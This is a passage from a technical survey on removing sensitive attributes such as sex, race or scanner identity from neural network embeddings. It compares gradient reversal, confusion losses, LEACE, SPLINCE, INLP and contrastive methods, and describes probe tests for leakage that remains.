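| 0.3 | 0.47 | 9.53 | 4.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.69 | 7.31 | 2.31 |
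| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 7.31 | 2.69 | −2.31 |
| −0.3 | 9.53 | 0.47 | −4.53 |

As in SigLIP, flipping the labels gives a larger gradient at the start of training than reversing the gradient's sign, though Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from this. Only the confusion loss has a gradient that changes sign where the classifier's logit is zero, so it brings the groups together even if the classifier is held fixed.

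Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, used a confusion loss on a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. Scanners leave traces in their images, which makes it hard to combine small studies. For each batch, training takes three steps:

1. Update the encoder and the age predictor to improve the age estimates.
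2. Freeze the encoder and update the scanner classifier to recognise the scanner.
3. Freeze the scanner classifier and update the encoder to lower the confusion loss.

Before starting this cycle, Dinsdale and colleagues trained the network on the first two losses until the age estimates stopped improving. The scanner classifier was therefore already accurate. If it had not been, confusing it would not have shown that scanner information had been removed.

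With scans from three studies, accuracy at identifying the scanner fell from 96% to 34%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The average error in predicted age rose from 3.24 to 3.38 years in the largest study and fell from 4.19 to 3.90 and from 2.89 to 2.56 in the other two. Much of the gain in the smaller studies came from giving all three studies equal weight. Equal weighting alone gave errors of 3.55, 3.90 and 2.62 years, so removing the scanner information reduced the error slightly in two studies and left it unchanged in the third. On a collection from 16 scanners, accuracy at identifying the scanner fell from 55.9% to 6.4%, almost the same as chance.

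The same method can remove information about sex. In an experiment with data from two studies, accuracy at predicting sex fell from 96% to 54% while the network also unlearned the scanner. Removal was much harder when sex was correlated with age. Dinsdale and colleagues built a training set in which 80% of the younger people were women and 80% of the older people were men. Unlearning on the whole set made the losses grow uncontrollably after about five passes. When they restricted the sex-removal steps to a balanced subset and still trained the age predictor on everyone, accuracy at predicting sex fell to 54% and the age errors stayed close to those of normal training.

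For comparison, Dinsdale and colleagues also trained a network with a gradient reversal layer on data from two studies. Its scanner classifier ended with an accuracy of 7.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the embedding still contained information that identified the scanner. They attribute this to the instability of such training. The classifier was in the swapped state from the example and had not yet corrected itself.

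To check the confusion loss, they froze the encoder and continued training the same scanner classifier until it stopped improving. This is better than relying on the classifier's last score, but it is not quite a fresh probe, because it starts from the classifier that the encoder has just learned to confuse. In a second task, labelling types of brain tissue, they trained a separate classifier to test removal. When the scanner classifier used for unlearning was attached to the narrow middle layer of the network, the separate classifier could still identify the scanner from the final layer with 100% accuracy, probably because connections that bypass the middle layer had carried the information. Attaching the scanner classifier to the final layer reduced this accuracy to 51%. The classifier used in training should therefore read the same embedding that other people will receive.

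### Chance accuracy in training, leakage afterwards

Ganin and Lempitsky noted that the second classifier's loss measures the difference between two groups of embeddings only if the classifier is optimal for the current encoder. In practice, the classifier gets one small update for each update of the encoder. If its accuracy is 50%, the encoder may have removed the attribute, or it may have changed faster than the classifier could adapt.

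The classifier also limits what the encoder can learn to remove. A linear classifier with weights w sends back a gradient proportional to w, which does not act on group differences orthogonal to w. If w is close to zero, the classifier is guessing and the encoder receives almost no gradient, however far apart the groups are. A larger classifier responds to more directions, but the encoder still trains only against the patterns the classifier currently uses.

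*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) was the first clear demonstration of the problem. The encoder read tweets word by word and learned either to predict the sentiment of a removed emoji or to detect whether the tweet had mentioned another user. A gradient reversal layer connected the encoder to a classifier for race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on location and dialect. Each training set had at least 160,000 tweets, balanced so that guessing would give 50% accuracy on every task and attribute.

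After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, with the same architecture and data as the first. This should have made the attribute harder to recover, since the encoder had been trained to hide it on those same tweets. For race in the sentiment task, the first classifier's accuracy was 49.0% and the new classifier's was 56.0%. On tweets not used to train the encoder, the new classifier reached 59.7%.

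| Task and attribute | Leakage without removal, % | Leakage after removal, % | Task accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 → 64.7 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 → 81.5 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 → 75.6 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 → 72.5 |

Gradient reversal removed more than half of the accuracy above chance for race in the first row, but only about a sixth of it for gender. The training classifier's accuracy was about 50% in every row, so anyone who looked only at that classifier would have concluded that all four attributes had been removed.

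The encoder did not fully hide the attributes even in the tweets it trained on. New classifiers trained on 90% of those tweets predicted the attributes in the other 10% with accuracies of 58.1% to 64.3%. Rare words may explain part of the leak, because they appear too seldom in training for an encoder to learn to hide what they reveal. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten encoders and ten new classifiers and found tweets for which nearly all the classifiers predicted the writer's race correctly. The words in those tweets were significantly rarer than the words in tweets on which the classifiers split evenly. If the same holds for images, an unusual item of clothing could keep revealing sex after the encoder has learned to hide the common cues.

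### Stronger and more numerous classifiers

If a weak training classifier is the problem, a stronger one should help. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger hidden layers, other values of λ, and several classifiers at once, each with different random starting weights. The table gives the new classifier's percentage accuracy for the best result from each type of change.

| Training classifier | Race (sentiment) | Gender | Age |
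|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| One, with 300 hidden units and λ = 1 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| One, with more hidden units | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| One, with a different λ | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Five | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

These figures are slightly biased in favor of the third and fourth rows because each shows the result from the best of five settings. The best setting also varied by attribute. It was 8,000 hidden units for gender and 500 for age, while for race no larger classifier beat the original.

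Stronger pressure soon damaged the main task. Leakage for age was lowest at λ = 5, but task accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with no removal. The same λ reduced the sentiment classifier to chance accuracy. With five training classifiers, accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five passes, and with ten the model could not learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg also restarted the training classifier's weights every few passes, trained it for a while before reversing its gradient, and added hidden layers. None of these changes improved on the other methods.

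The results were more erratic when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data. Leakage was 73.5% without removal. It was 60.6% with one training classifier of standard size, 70.8% with two, 67.9% with three and 58.6% with five. Larger classifiers left more leakage than the single standard one, between 63.8% and 69.4%. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should rely on such training to make a representation independent of a sensitive attribute, and that a developer must check the result with a separately trained classifier.

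Some researchers have since stopped using gradient reversal for this purpose. *BLIND* compares its method with later removal techniques, which it notes handle leakage better. Other researchers still use gradient reversal and adjust the number, placement and strength of the classifiers. *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection with Language-Invariant Multimodal Bi-Geometric Adversarial Learning* (2026) tries to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech in languages absent from its training data. It attaches gradient-reversal classifiers at several stages of the network to suppress traces of the language. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses one demographic classifier on a language model and tries five strengths from 0 to 1 to measure the trade-off between fairness and task performance.

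Training with the confusion loss still requires a separate check. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* applied Dinsdale and colleagues' method to disease classification and stopped training after five passes, when disease accuracy had stopped rising and the group classifier's accuracy had stopped falling. Elazar and Goldberg's experiments show that the group classifier's plateau is an unreliable signal, because its accuracy can settle at chance while a newly trained classifier still finds the attribute.

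### Training only a small correction

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, leave CLIP's encoders unchanged and learn a correction to add to each image embedding. They first train a classifier to predict race, age and gender from CLIP's embeddings of 86,700 faces. Then they freeze the classifier and train the correction on

L = L_recon + L_ent − 0.0001 L_attr

L_recon is the distance between the corrected embedding and the original. L_ent is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any group, so minimising it favours equal probabilities, much like the confusion loss. The last term is the reversed classification loss. (L_ent and L_attr are sums over the three attributes.)

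Seth and colleagues report that the reversed loss alone flipped the predicted labels instead of making the classifier less certain, as the example with a fixed w predicts. This explains why they added L_ent. They weighted the reversed loss 10,000 times less than the other losses, so it probably contributes little to the result.

Seth and colleagues measured bias with a skew score, the logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of the images that match a caption and its share of all the images. A score of 0 means the group is represented proportionally. For the most over-represented group and positive captions, the average skew on FairFace fell from 0.36 to 0.10 for age and from 0.29 to 0.19 for gender. On their own dataset of people in everyday scenes, however, the skew for race and positive captions rose from 0.16 to 0.39. ImageNet accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.8%. They also tried training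 the classifier and the correction together, as in ordinary gradient reversal, but the training did not converge.

As evidence that the attributes have gone, Seth and colleagues offer two-dimensional plots in which the groups overlap, maps of the image regions that influence a match, and a rise from 45% to 71% in CLIP's error rate on the class "man". None of these is a fresh probe, and there is a specific reason to want one. For CLIP, the correction is a linear function of the embedding, so the corrected embedding is a linear function of the original:

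x′ = (I + A)x + b

Unless I + A maps some direction to zero, this step is reversible, and any linear probe that worked on x has an exact equivalent that works on x′. Shrinking the gap between women and men from 0.3 to 0.003 could reduce the frozen classifier to chance accuracy, but a new probe could compensate with weights 100 times as large. The method may help reduce bias in image search, where people use the similarities directly, but it gives little protection to embeddings that a hospital sends to someone else.

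### Chest X-rays, speech and drawing styles

*AdFair-CLIP* (Yi, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains the encoders themselves on chest X-rays and radiology reports. Training minimizes the usual contrastive loss minus 0.3 times the loss of a classifier that predicts race or gender. The classifier takes the image and text features together as input, before their projection into the shared space, and its loss gives more weight to rare groups.

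In Yi and colleagues' tests of zero-shot diagnosis of five conditions, accuracy was 57.8% with ordinary CLIP training, 60.9% after training against race and 58.8% after training against gender. The largest gap between groups in the rates of correct detections or false alarms fell from 15.8 to 6.0 points for race and from 11.6 to 8.7 for gender. When the classifier used only image features, the gap for race was 8.2 points, which suggests that some of the bias came from the reports.

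The test set had only 450 images, 90 for each condition. With three racial groups, that leaves about 30 images per group for each condition, so a single image changes a detection rate by about three percentage points. Yi and colleagues averaged over three training runs, but all three used the same test images. They did not report testing the embeddings with a fresh probe for race or gender, so the smaller gaps are evidence only about diagnoses. It is unknown how much an attacker could still learn about either attribute from the embeddings.

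*Fair Cognitive Impairment Detection Through Unlearning* (Nguyen, Cheng and Amiri, 2026) applies gradient reversal to a model that detects mild cognitive impairment (a noticeable decline in memory, language or thinking) from recorded speech, text and images. They report better detection than the previous best multilingual system and substantially smaller gaps between the sexes and between languages. Their code repository, *FMD*, has separate runs for removing information about sex and about language on each of two datasets, and for training on one dataset and testing on the other.

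The benchmark site Wizwand lists F1 scores for Nguyen and colleagues' model. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with 100 as the best. The model scored 92.6 on one dataset and 60.1 on the other, but these scores fell to 45.5 and 42.3 when it was trained on the opposite dataset. Removing sex or language evidently did not remove everything specific to a dataset. Nguyen and colleagues do not mention a fresh probe in the abstract or in the repository's list of runs.

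In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied gradient reversal to CLIP's general knowledge of image styles. They wanted a model that had effectively never seen the images in DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. They attached a classifier to the second-to-last layer of the image encoder and trained it to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while the reversed gradient made the two harder to tell apart. At the same time, they trained the model normally on 595,000 captioned images to protect its other abilities.

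| Accuracy, % | Original CLIP | Captioned images only | With gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| Photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Compared with the middle column, which is the fair baseline, gradient reversal lowered accuracy by 14.0 points on clip art and 4.2 on the 33 other datasets, so the forgetting was only partly selective. Son and colleagues use these accuracies to measure how well unlearning worked, and the table contains no fresh-probe result. The model still recognised more than half of the clip art, so its embeddings of those images clearly carried more information than noise. Removing style as an attribute would also require making sketches and photographs resemble each other, which is different from making them resemble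 noise.

Son and colleagues argue that forcing a whole pretrained encoder to ignore style destroys useful features, and in their experiments it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. They instead give the image encoder two output projections, one for the object and one for the style, and penalise correlation between them. The layers below keep their information about style, and only the object embedding is supposed to lose it. This could suit a developer who wants to stop a classifier from using an attribute as a shortcut. For privacy, only the object embedding would be safe to share, and only if a newly trained probe could not recover the attribute from it. The penalty as described covers only correlations between entries in matching positions, so the first entry of one embedding could still be used to predict the second entry of the other.

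## Removing an attribute without reversing a gradient

Editing the finished embeddings, without changing the encoder, is simpler than reversing an alignment loss or training against a classifier. Unlike those methods, it can guarantee that a newly trained linear probe will fail to recover the attribute. A hospital would compute its embeddings as usual, apply a fixed formula to each one and send out only the edited embeddings.

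### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* proved that equal group averages are both sufficient and necessary for linear guardedness, and the argument is short.

If women and men have the same average embedding m, a linear predictor of gender with output w · x + b has the same average output, w · m + b, for both groups. With a convex loss, whose graph never bends downwards, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average output. Predicting w · m + b for everyone therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor, whatever w is.

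Now suppose the averages differ. Start from the best constant guess under the logistic loss, with w = 0. The slope of the loss with respect to w is

−p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

where p is the share of women, and m₁ and m₀ are the average embeddings of women and men. This is not zero, so a small step towards m₁ − m₀ gives a linear predictor that beats the constant.

The result concerns expected loss, so a linear score can still rank the groups better than chance, as He and colleagues point out. If three women score −1, −1 and 2 and every man scores 0, both groups average 0, but a man scores higher than a woman two times out of three. A logistic probe trained to the optimum would give this score no weight, but an attacker could still use it.

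### LEACE in two dimensions

LEACE equalises the averages with one formula. For an attribute with two values it is

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

where d = m₁ − m₀, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which records how their entries vary together. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) The fraction is a single number, so the formula subtracts some multiple of d from each embedding. For the women's average that multiple is exactly one more than for the men's, so the two averages end up in the same place.

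Suppose four photographs have the embeddings below. The women's embeddings average (1, 0) and the men's average (−1, 0), so d = (2, 0) and the averages differ only in the first entry. For these embeddings, LEACE replaces the first entry with a copy of the second rather than simply setting it to zero.

| Photograph | Original | First entry set to 0 | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
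| Woman B | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Man A | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Man B | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits equalise the averages, but the average squared change is 2 for the obvious fix and 1 for LEACE. The two entries tend to rise and fall together, so LEACE can use the second to keep the part of the first that is unrelated to sex. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any linear map, with a shift allowed, that equalises the averages. In its test on short biographies, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

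Dot-product similarity is a linear score, so after LEACE women and men have the same average similarity to "a woman", "a man" and every other text. With sign reversal, training would have to be stopped carefully to do this for even one pair of texts. But cosine similarity also divides by the embedding's length, which can make the averages differ again. For example, if two women have embeddings (2, 1) and (0, 1) and two men both have (1, 1), the averages match, but after rescaling to length 1 the first entries average 0.45 for the women and 0.71 for the men. Anyone who uses LEACE with CLIP should therefore check the averages again after rescaling.

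The guarantee also holds only on the data used to fit the formula, and a new set of patients will have slightly different averages. It does not cover nonlinear predictors either. The two groups in the four-photograph example end up with identical embeddings, but this does not happen in general. In the chest X-ray test described earlier, a small neural network could still detect sex almost perfectly after LEACE.

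LEACE needs attribute labels only for fitting, not for processing new embeddings. A variant also uses each person's true label when it is applied, shifting all women's embeddings by one fixed amount and all men's by another so that the averages match. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* warns that this can make an attribute easier to recover with a nonlinear classifier. For instance, suppose one entry is always a whole number, averaging 1 for women and 0.5 for men. Subtracting 0.5 from every woman's value equalises the averages, but every woman now has a fraction while every man still has a whole number.

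### Keeping the link to the task

If the attribute is correlated with the task, deleting the direction that separates the groups can also weaken the task signal. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this with SPLINCE, which reduces the covariance between the embedding and the attribute to zero, as LEACE does, while leaving the covariance between the embedding and the task label unchanged.

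Suppose only woman A is ill. With illness coded as 1 and health as 0, the covariance of the original embeddings with illness is (0.5, 0.25). LEACE changes it to (0.25, 0.25). SPLINCE preserves the original covariance by mapping each embedding to (2x₂, x₂), where x₂ is its second entry. This puts woman A and man A at (2, 1) and the other two at (−2, −1). The average squared change is 2, twice that of LEACE.

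An existing rule that classifies a person as ill when the first entry exceeds 1.5 would still detect woman A after SPLINCE but miss her after LEACE. After SPLINCE, the rule would also wrongly flag man A, whose embedding is now the same as hers. A new classifier would benefit less from SPLINCE. Both methods keep only the second entry, in different proportions, so a linear classifier trained from scratch could make the same predictions from either. SPLINCE is most useful when an existing classifier must keep working, or when training penalises large weights. It cannot help if the attribute and the task have covariances with the embedding in the same direction, because no map can both delete that direction and preserve it.

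Neither method equalises the averages among people with the same diagnosis. A task-conditional version of LEACE by He and colleagues is designed to do this.

### Coordinates and directions

Some methods edit individual entries of the embedding instead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested one such method, SFID, on CLIP's embeddings of FairFace photographs. SFID trains a classifier to predict an attribute and picks the 100 entries, out of 512, that the classifier relies on most. It then replaces each one with its average over the images the classifier is least sure about.

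Their own method uses iterative null-space projection (INLP) to delete directions from the embeddings. INLP trains a linear classifier, removes the part of every embedding that the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what is left. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a linear probe for the attribute each method tried to remove.

| Attribute | Guessing | Original | 100 entries replaced | 1 direction deleted | 5 deleted | 10 deleted |
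|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 14.3 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 19.1 |
| Gender | 50.0 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 59.3 |
| Age | 11.1 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 |

Replacing a fifth of the embedding lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the remaining 412 entries evidently contained nearly all of the same information. The choice of entries also depended on the dataset. For gender, only 40 of the top 100 entries on FairFace were also in the top 100 on FACET, another dataset of people.

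Zhao and colleagues also argue that the entries for different attributes overlap, so that editing one attribute damages others. The top 100 entries for gender and race had 37 in common, and those for age and gender had 31. But those for age and race had only 20 in common, close to the 19.5 or so that two random sets of 100 would share.

Deleting directions has side effects too. Removing ten gender directions did not affect how well probes predicted race and age, but removing ten age directions reduced accuracy on race to 30.8% and on gender from 94.7% to 55.5%. That gender accuracy is lower than when gender was the target. A developer who wants to remove age and keep gender would need a more selective method.

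Deleting the one direction a classifier used did little to remove gender, but one direction is enough for LEACE because it deletes the difference between the groups' averages. For the four photographs, the best linear classifier subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives 1 for each woman and −1 for each man. Deleting the direction it uses leaves the average of the two entries, which is 1.5 and −0.5 for the women and 0.5 and −1.5 for the men. The groups' averages still differ, and a second round would delete all that remains. For an attribute with k groups, LEACE needs to delete at most k − 1 directions, or six for FairFace's seven racial groups.

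INLP can also stop too soon. After the first deletion, a logistic classifier gets only two of the four photographs right, which is chance accuracy, but stopping there would leave the averages unequal.

### Going beyond linear classifiers

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extended INLP to nonlinear classifiers. They train a small neural network f whose output f(x) is positive for one group, negative for the other and zero when the network is undecided. Each embedding then moves towards the undecided boundary:

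x ← x − f(x) ∇f(x) / |∇f(x)|²

They then train a new network on the edited embeddings and repeat. If f is linear, a single step lands exactly on the boundary, and the method is the same as INLP.

Iskander and colleagues considered increasing the network's ordinary loss, but rejected this because its gradient almost vanishes for the embeddings that reveal the attribute most clearly. Their update instead includes a factor f(x), which moves those embeddings the most, and the movement falls to zero at the decision boundary. Reversing the gradient's sign has the same weakness as increasing the ordinary loss when image-text pairs are well matched.

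They tested their method on embeddings of words with a male or female bias. After INLP, a linear classifier recovered the bias 55.0% of the time and a nonlinear one 94.4%. After their method, the figures were 56.6% and 69.9%. Their method greatly reduced nonlinear recovery, but much of the attribute remained recoverable, and the method has no equivalent of LEACE's proof.

### Editing the search query

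A developer who only wants fairer image search can edit the text embedding of the query. *SEM* (Sparse Embedding Modulation; Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Each number, called a neuron, is meant to represent something more specific than an entry of the original embedding does.

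The method gives each neuron two scores between 0 and 1. The content score is the share of neutral prompts that activate the neuron less than the query does. The bias score is high if prompts for one group, such as "a photo of a man", activate it more than both neutral prompts and prompts for other groups do. The two scores set a multiplier:

M = (1 + content − bias)²

A neuron with a content score of 0.3 and a bias score of 0.9 has M = 0.16, so it keeps 16% of its activation and takes the other 84% from the neutral prompts. A neuron with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 has M = 2.89, which amplifies it. The decoder then turns the edited list back into a text embedding.

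To justify working on neurons, Guimard and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a profession and measured how much its outputs revealed about gender or race. Their disentanglement score is 1 if the outputs reveal nothing and 0 if they reveal as much as the full features. The score was as low as 5–15% for CLIP's embeddings. With the autoencoder, it was about twice as high for gender and more than five times as high for race. The autoencoder makes the attributes easier to edit separately but does not remove them, since probes trained to predict gender and race directly still did so almost perfectly from both CLIP's embeddings and the autoencoder's representation.

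The method doesn't require labelled photographs or changes to CLIP's weights, and one version doesn't require a list of biased prompts either. Guimard and colleagues report fairer retrieval and zero-shot classification on four datasets. Like other edits to text embeddings, the method does not protect the image embeddings.

### Training in which the attribute never helps

If someone is going to train an encoder anyway, they can choose the comparisons so that learning the attribute brings no benefit. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, do this with a loss that keeps its normal sign:

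L = −Σ_i (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_{n∈N(i)} exp(z_i·z_n/τ) ]

Here z_i is the representation of image i, and P(i) contains the other images with the same task label. N(i) contains only images with a different task label and the same protected attribute.

Suppose the task is to recognise bags under the eyes and image i shows a woman who has them. Her matches are women and men with bags under their eyes, and her mismatches are all women without them. Representing sex would make her more similar to the mismatches and less similar to the male matches, which would raise the loss. With ordinary comparisons, many of the mismatches would be men, and representing sex would lower the loss on skewed data.

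Park and colleagues tested this on CelebA, using the dataset's "attractive" label as the task and sex as the protected attribute. The gap below is the average difference in how often the classifier gave each answer to women and to men with the same true label.

| Training | Gap, points | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised contrastive loss | 30.5 | 80.5 |
| The same with a gradient reversal layer | 21.0 | 76.6 |
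| Mismatches from the same sex only | 11.5 | 79.1 |
| The same with equal weight for each group | 6.5 | 79.1 |

When only 5% of the training images had a sex label and a classifier predicted the rest, the gap was 18.8 points, still smaller than the gap under gradient reversal with every image labelled. These figures measure decisions, so they do not show how well a probe could recover sex.

Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, measured how well a speaker's identity could be recovered, using 100 hours of speech from 251 people. Each comparison used recordings of a single speaker, so identity could not help distinguish matches from mismatches. A linear classifier's accuracy at naming the speaker fell from 93.4% to 71.2%, while accuracy at recognising speech sounds rose slightly, from 63.6% to 64.3%. Guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time, so most of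 the information about the speaker survived. This is probably because the loss removes the reward for representing the speaker but adds no penalty for doing so. Park and colleagues' loss does penalise representing sex, because its matches include people of the other sex.

The same idea could work for CLIP if each batch contained only women or only men. Anything the captions in a batch share would cancel out of the image term, as it does under sign reversal, so recognising sex would not reduce the loss. However, this training would do little to remove sex from an encoder that already represents it.

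### Choosing a method

| Method | Labels needed | Computing | Access to weights | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversal | Captions or class names that state the attribute | Further training of the encoder | Yes | None |
| LEACE | Attribute | Averages and one covariance matrix | No | Stops linear predictors on the fitting data |
| SPLINCE | Attribute and task | Similar to LEACE | No | As LEACE, and keeps the covariance with the task |
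| Repeated linear projection | Attribute | Several linear classifiers | No | None for a fixed number of directions |
| Iterative gradient-based projection | Attribute | Several small networks | No | None |
| Sparse Embedding Modulation | None, or prompts that name the groups | One autoencoder, trained once | No | None |
| Within-group contrastive training | Attribute, and usually task | Full training of an encoder | Yes | None |

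The methods also differ in how easily someone could recover the attribute. LEACE maps many different embeddings to the same point, so nobody can calculate the original from the result alone. But anyone who has the image and the original encoder can skip the projection and compute an unedited embedding. In the setting that He and colleagues assume, the hospital keeps the X-rays and recipients get only the erased embeddings, so a public encoder doesn't help them. If a company instead publishes an encoder with LEACE as its last step, a user can delete that step. Merging the step into the encoder's final layer would not prevent recovery, because the layer below still contains the attribute.

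Reversing the gradient's sign changes the encoder itself, so there is no separate removal step that someone could delete. It still gives little protection if the original weights are public, as CLIP's are, and further training may restore what it removed.

LEACE is a better starting point than sign reversal for embeddings that a hospital shares without the images. It takes little compute, cannot overshoot and has a proof that covers linear attackers, though a nonlinear attacker may still recover the attribute. If other people will run the encoder on their own images, the developer has to change its weights. Within-group training is worth considering if that encoder will be trained from scratch.

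Sign reversal is better suited than LEACE to breaking links between individual people and private facts, as in SALMUBench. If each of that benchmark's 774 people were a separate group, LEACE could have to delete 773 directions to equalise the groups' average embeddings. A 512-number embedding has only 512 independent directions, so LEACE could leave every photograph with the same embedding.

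## Testing whether the attribute can still be recovered

The proofs for LEACE and SPLINCE cover only linear predictors, and the methods that retrain an encoder have no guarantee. A developer therefore has to test whether someone could still recover the attribute. The tests below start with the least demanding. They all need images with known attribute labels, showing people whose images were not used in the unlearning.

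### Similarity to text under several wordings

The first test is to repeat zero-shot classification. Each photograph's score is its similarity to "a photo of a woman" minus its similarity to "a photo of a man". An AUROC near 0.5 for these scores is a pass. An AUROC of 0.1 is as bad as 0.9, because reversing the sign of the scores turns one into the other.

One pair of sentences is too few, since training may have changed the model's response to only those sentences. The developer should also try wordings that the forget set did not contain, such as "a female patient" and "a male patient", and report the worst result as well as the average. In *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) include a similar requirement in their definition of attribute unlearning for chatbots that accept images, which is that the chatbot must withhold the attribute even when the question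 comes in a form that the unlearning never used.

In SALMUBench, Selvas-Sala and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on how the captions were worded. Five passes of sign reversal sharply lowered the average similarity between faces and full private captions, but raised it from 0.183 to 0.204 for captions with only the name and the private fact.

An encoder can pass the test under every wording even if its image embeddings haven't changed. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, showed this with image classifiers, whose final layer acts like the class texts in CLIP. They ran gradient ascent with a retain loss on that layer alone, which left the features below it unchanged. Accuracy on the unwanted CIFAR-10 class fell from 94.0% to 0, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.1%, slightly better than when they updated the whole network.

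Gao and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised network with fixed features, gradient ascent makes the class's weights point away from its average image. The equivalent in CLIP would be a text embedding for "a woman" that points away from photographs of women.

### A new linear probe

The next step is to freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for a new set of people, and train a logistic regression on them to predict the attribute. When embeddings have length 1, their similarity to a text is a weighted sum of their entries, with weights set by the text. The logistic regression is a linear probe that can use any weights, including ones that no sentence would produce, so it tests much more than any list of wordings can.

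Pujol Vidal and colleagues used Alignment Calibration to remove the concept of dogs from CLIP and MERU, then trained such probes. The figures are accuracy on dogs, in percent.

| Test images | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, linear probe | MERU, zero-shot | MERU, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.2 | 85.2 | 0 | 85.5 |
| STL-10 | 83.1 | 92.4 | 38.0 | 93.6 |
| Pets | 31.5 | 87.5 | 10.8 | 86.7 |

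MERU forgot far more than CLIP when measured by zero-shot accuracy, but the two models differed very little in probe accuracy. The probe on CLIP's features was also only slightly less accurate for dogs than for the retained CIFAR-10 classes, on which it scored 89.9%. Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that the method breaks the link between images and text while preserving the visual features. Without probe results for the original encoders, however, we can't tell whether unlearning slightly weakened those features.

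Gao and colleagues probed classifiers after gradient ascent with a retain loss. The table gives percentage accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class. The last column comes from assigning each image to the class with the nearest average embedding.

| Classifier | Own output | Linear probe | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Trained without the class | 0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
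| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| Training on random labels | 0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |

In the second row, the probe still reached 77.4% accuracy on a network that had never trained on the class, because features learned from nine kinds of object also help to recognise a tenth. To allow for this, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) adds a difference score, which is positive when an unlearned model contains more information about the class than visual features encode anyway.

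Gradient ascent did well here compared with the reference network, which never saw the class, but it did worse when it had to remove more classes. With three CIFAR-10 classes to forget, the probe scored 73.9% after gradient ascent and 67.3% on the reference network. With 20 classes to forget from Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of everyday objects, the scores were 54.7% and 30.4%.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a score below the reference. Gao and colleagues count it as a success. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) aim for the range of results from ten networks trained without the data, and treat a clear departure from that range as a sign of imperfect unlearning. Each position makes sense for a different goal, but a developer who wants embeddings to reveal nothing about sex should aim for a score at chance.

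### Nearest neighbours and small networks

A nearest-neighbour probe labels each image by a vote among the labelled images with the closest embeddings. It can pick up groups that form several separate clusters, which a linear probe may miss. It works less well for an attribute that affects only a few directions, because every entry of the embedding counts towards distance and the attribute hardly changes which images are nearest. A small neural network can learn which directions matter and combine them nonlinearly.

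Sourget and colleagues tried all three on their six chest X-ray encoders, none of which had undergone unlearning. The network had one hidden layer. These are the average AUROCs for race.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
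| CheXzero | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

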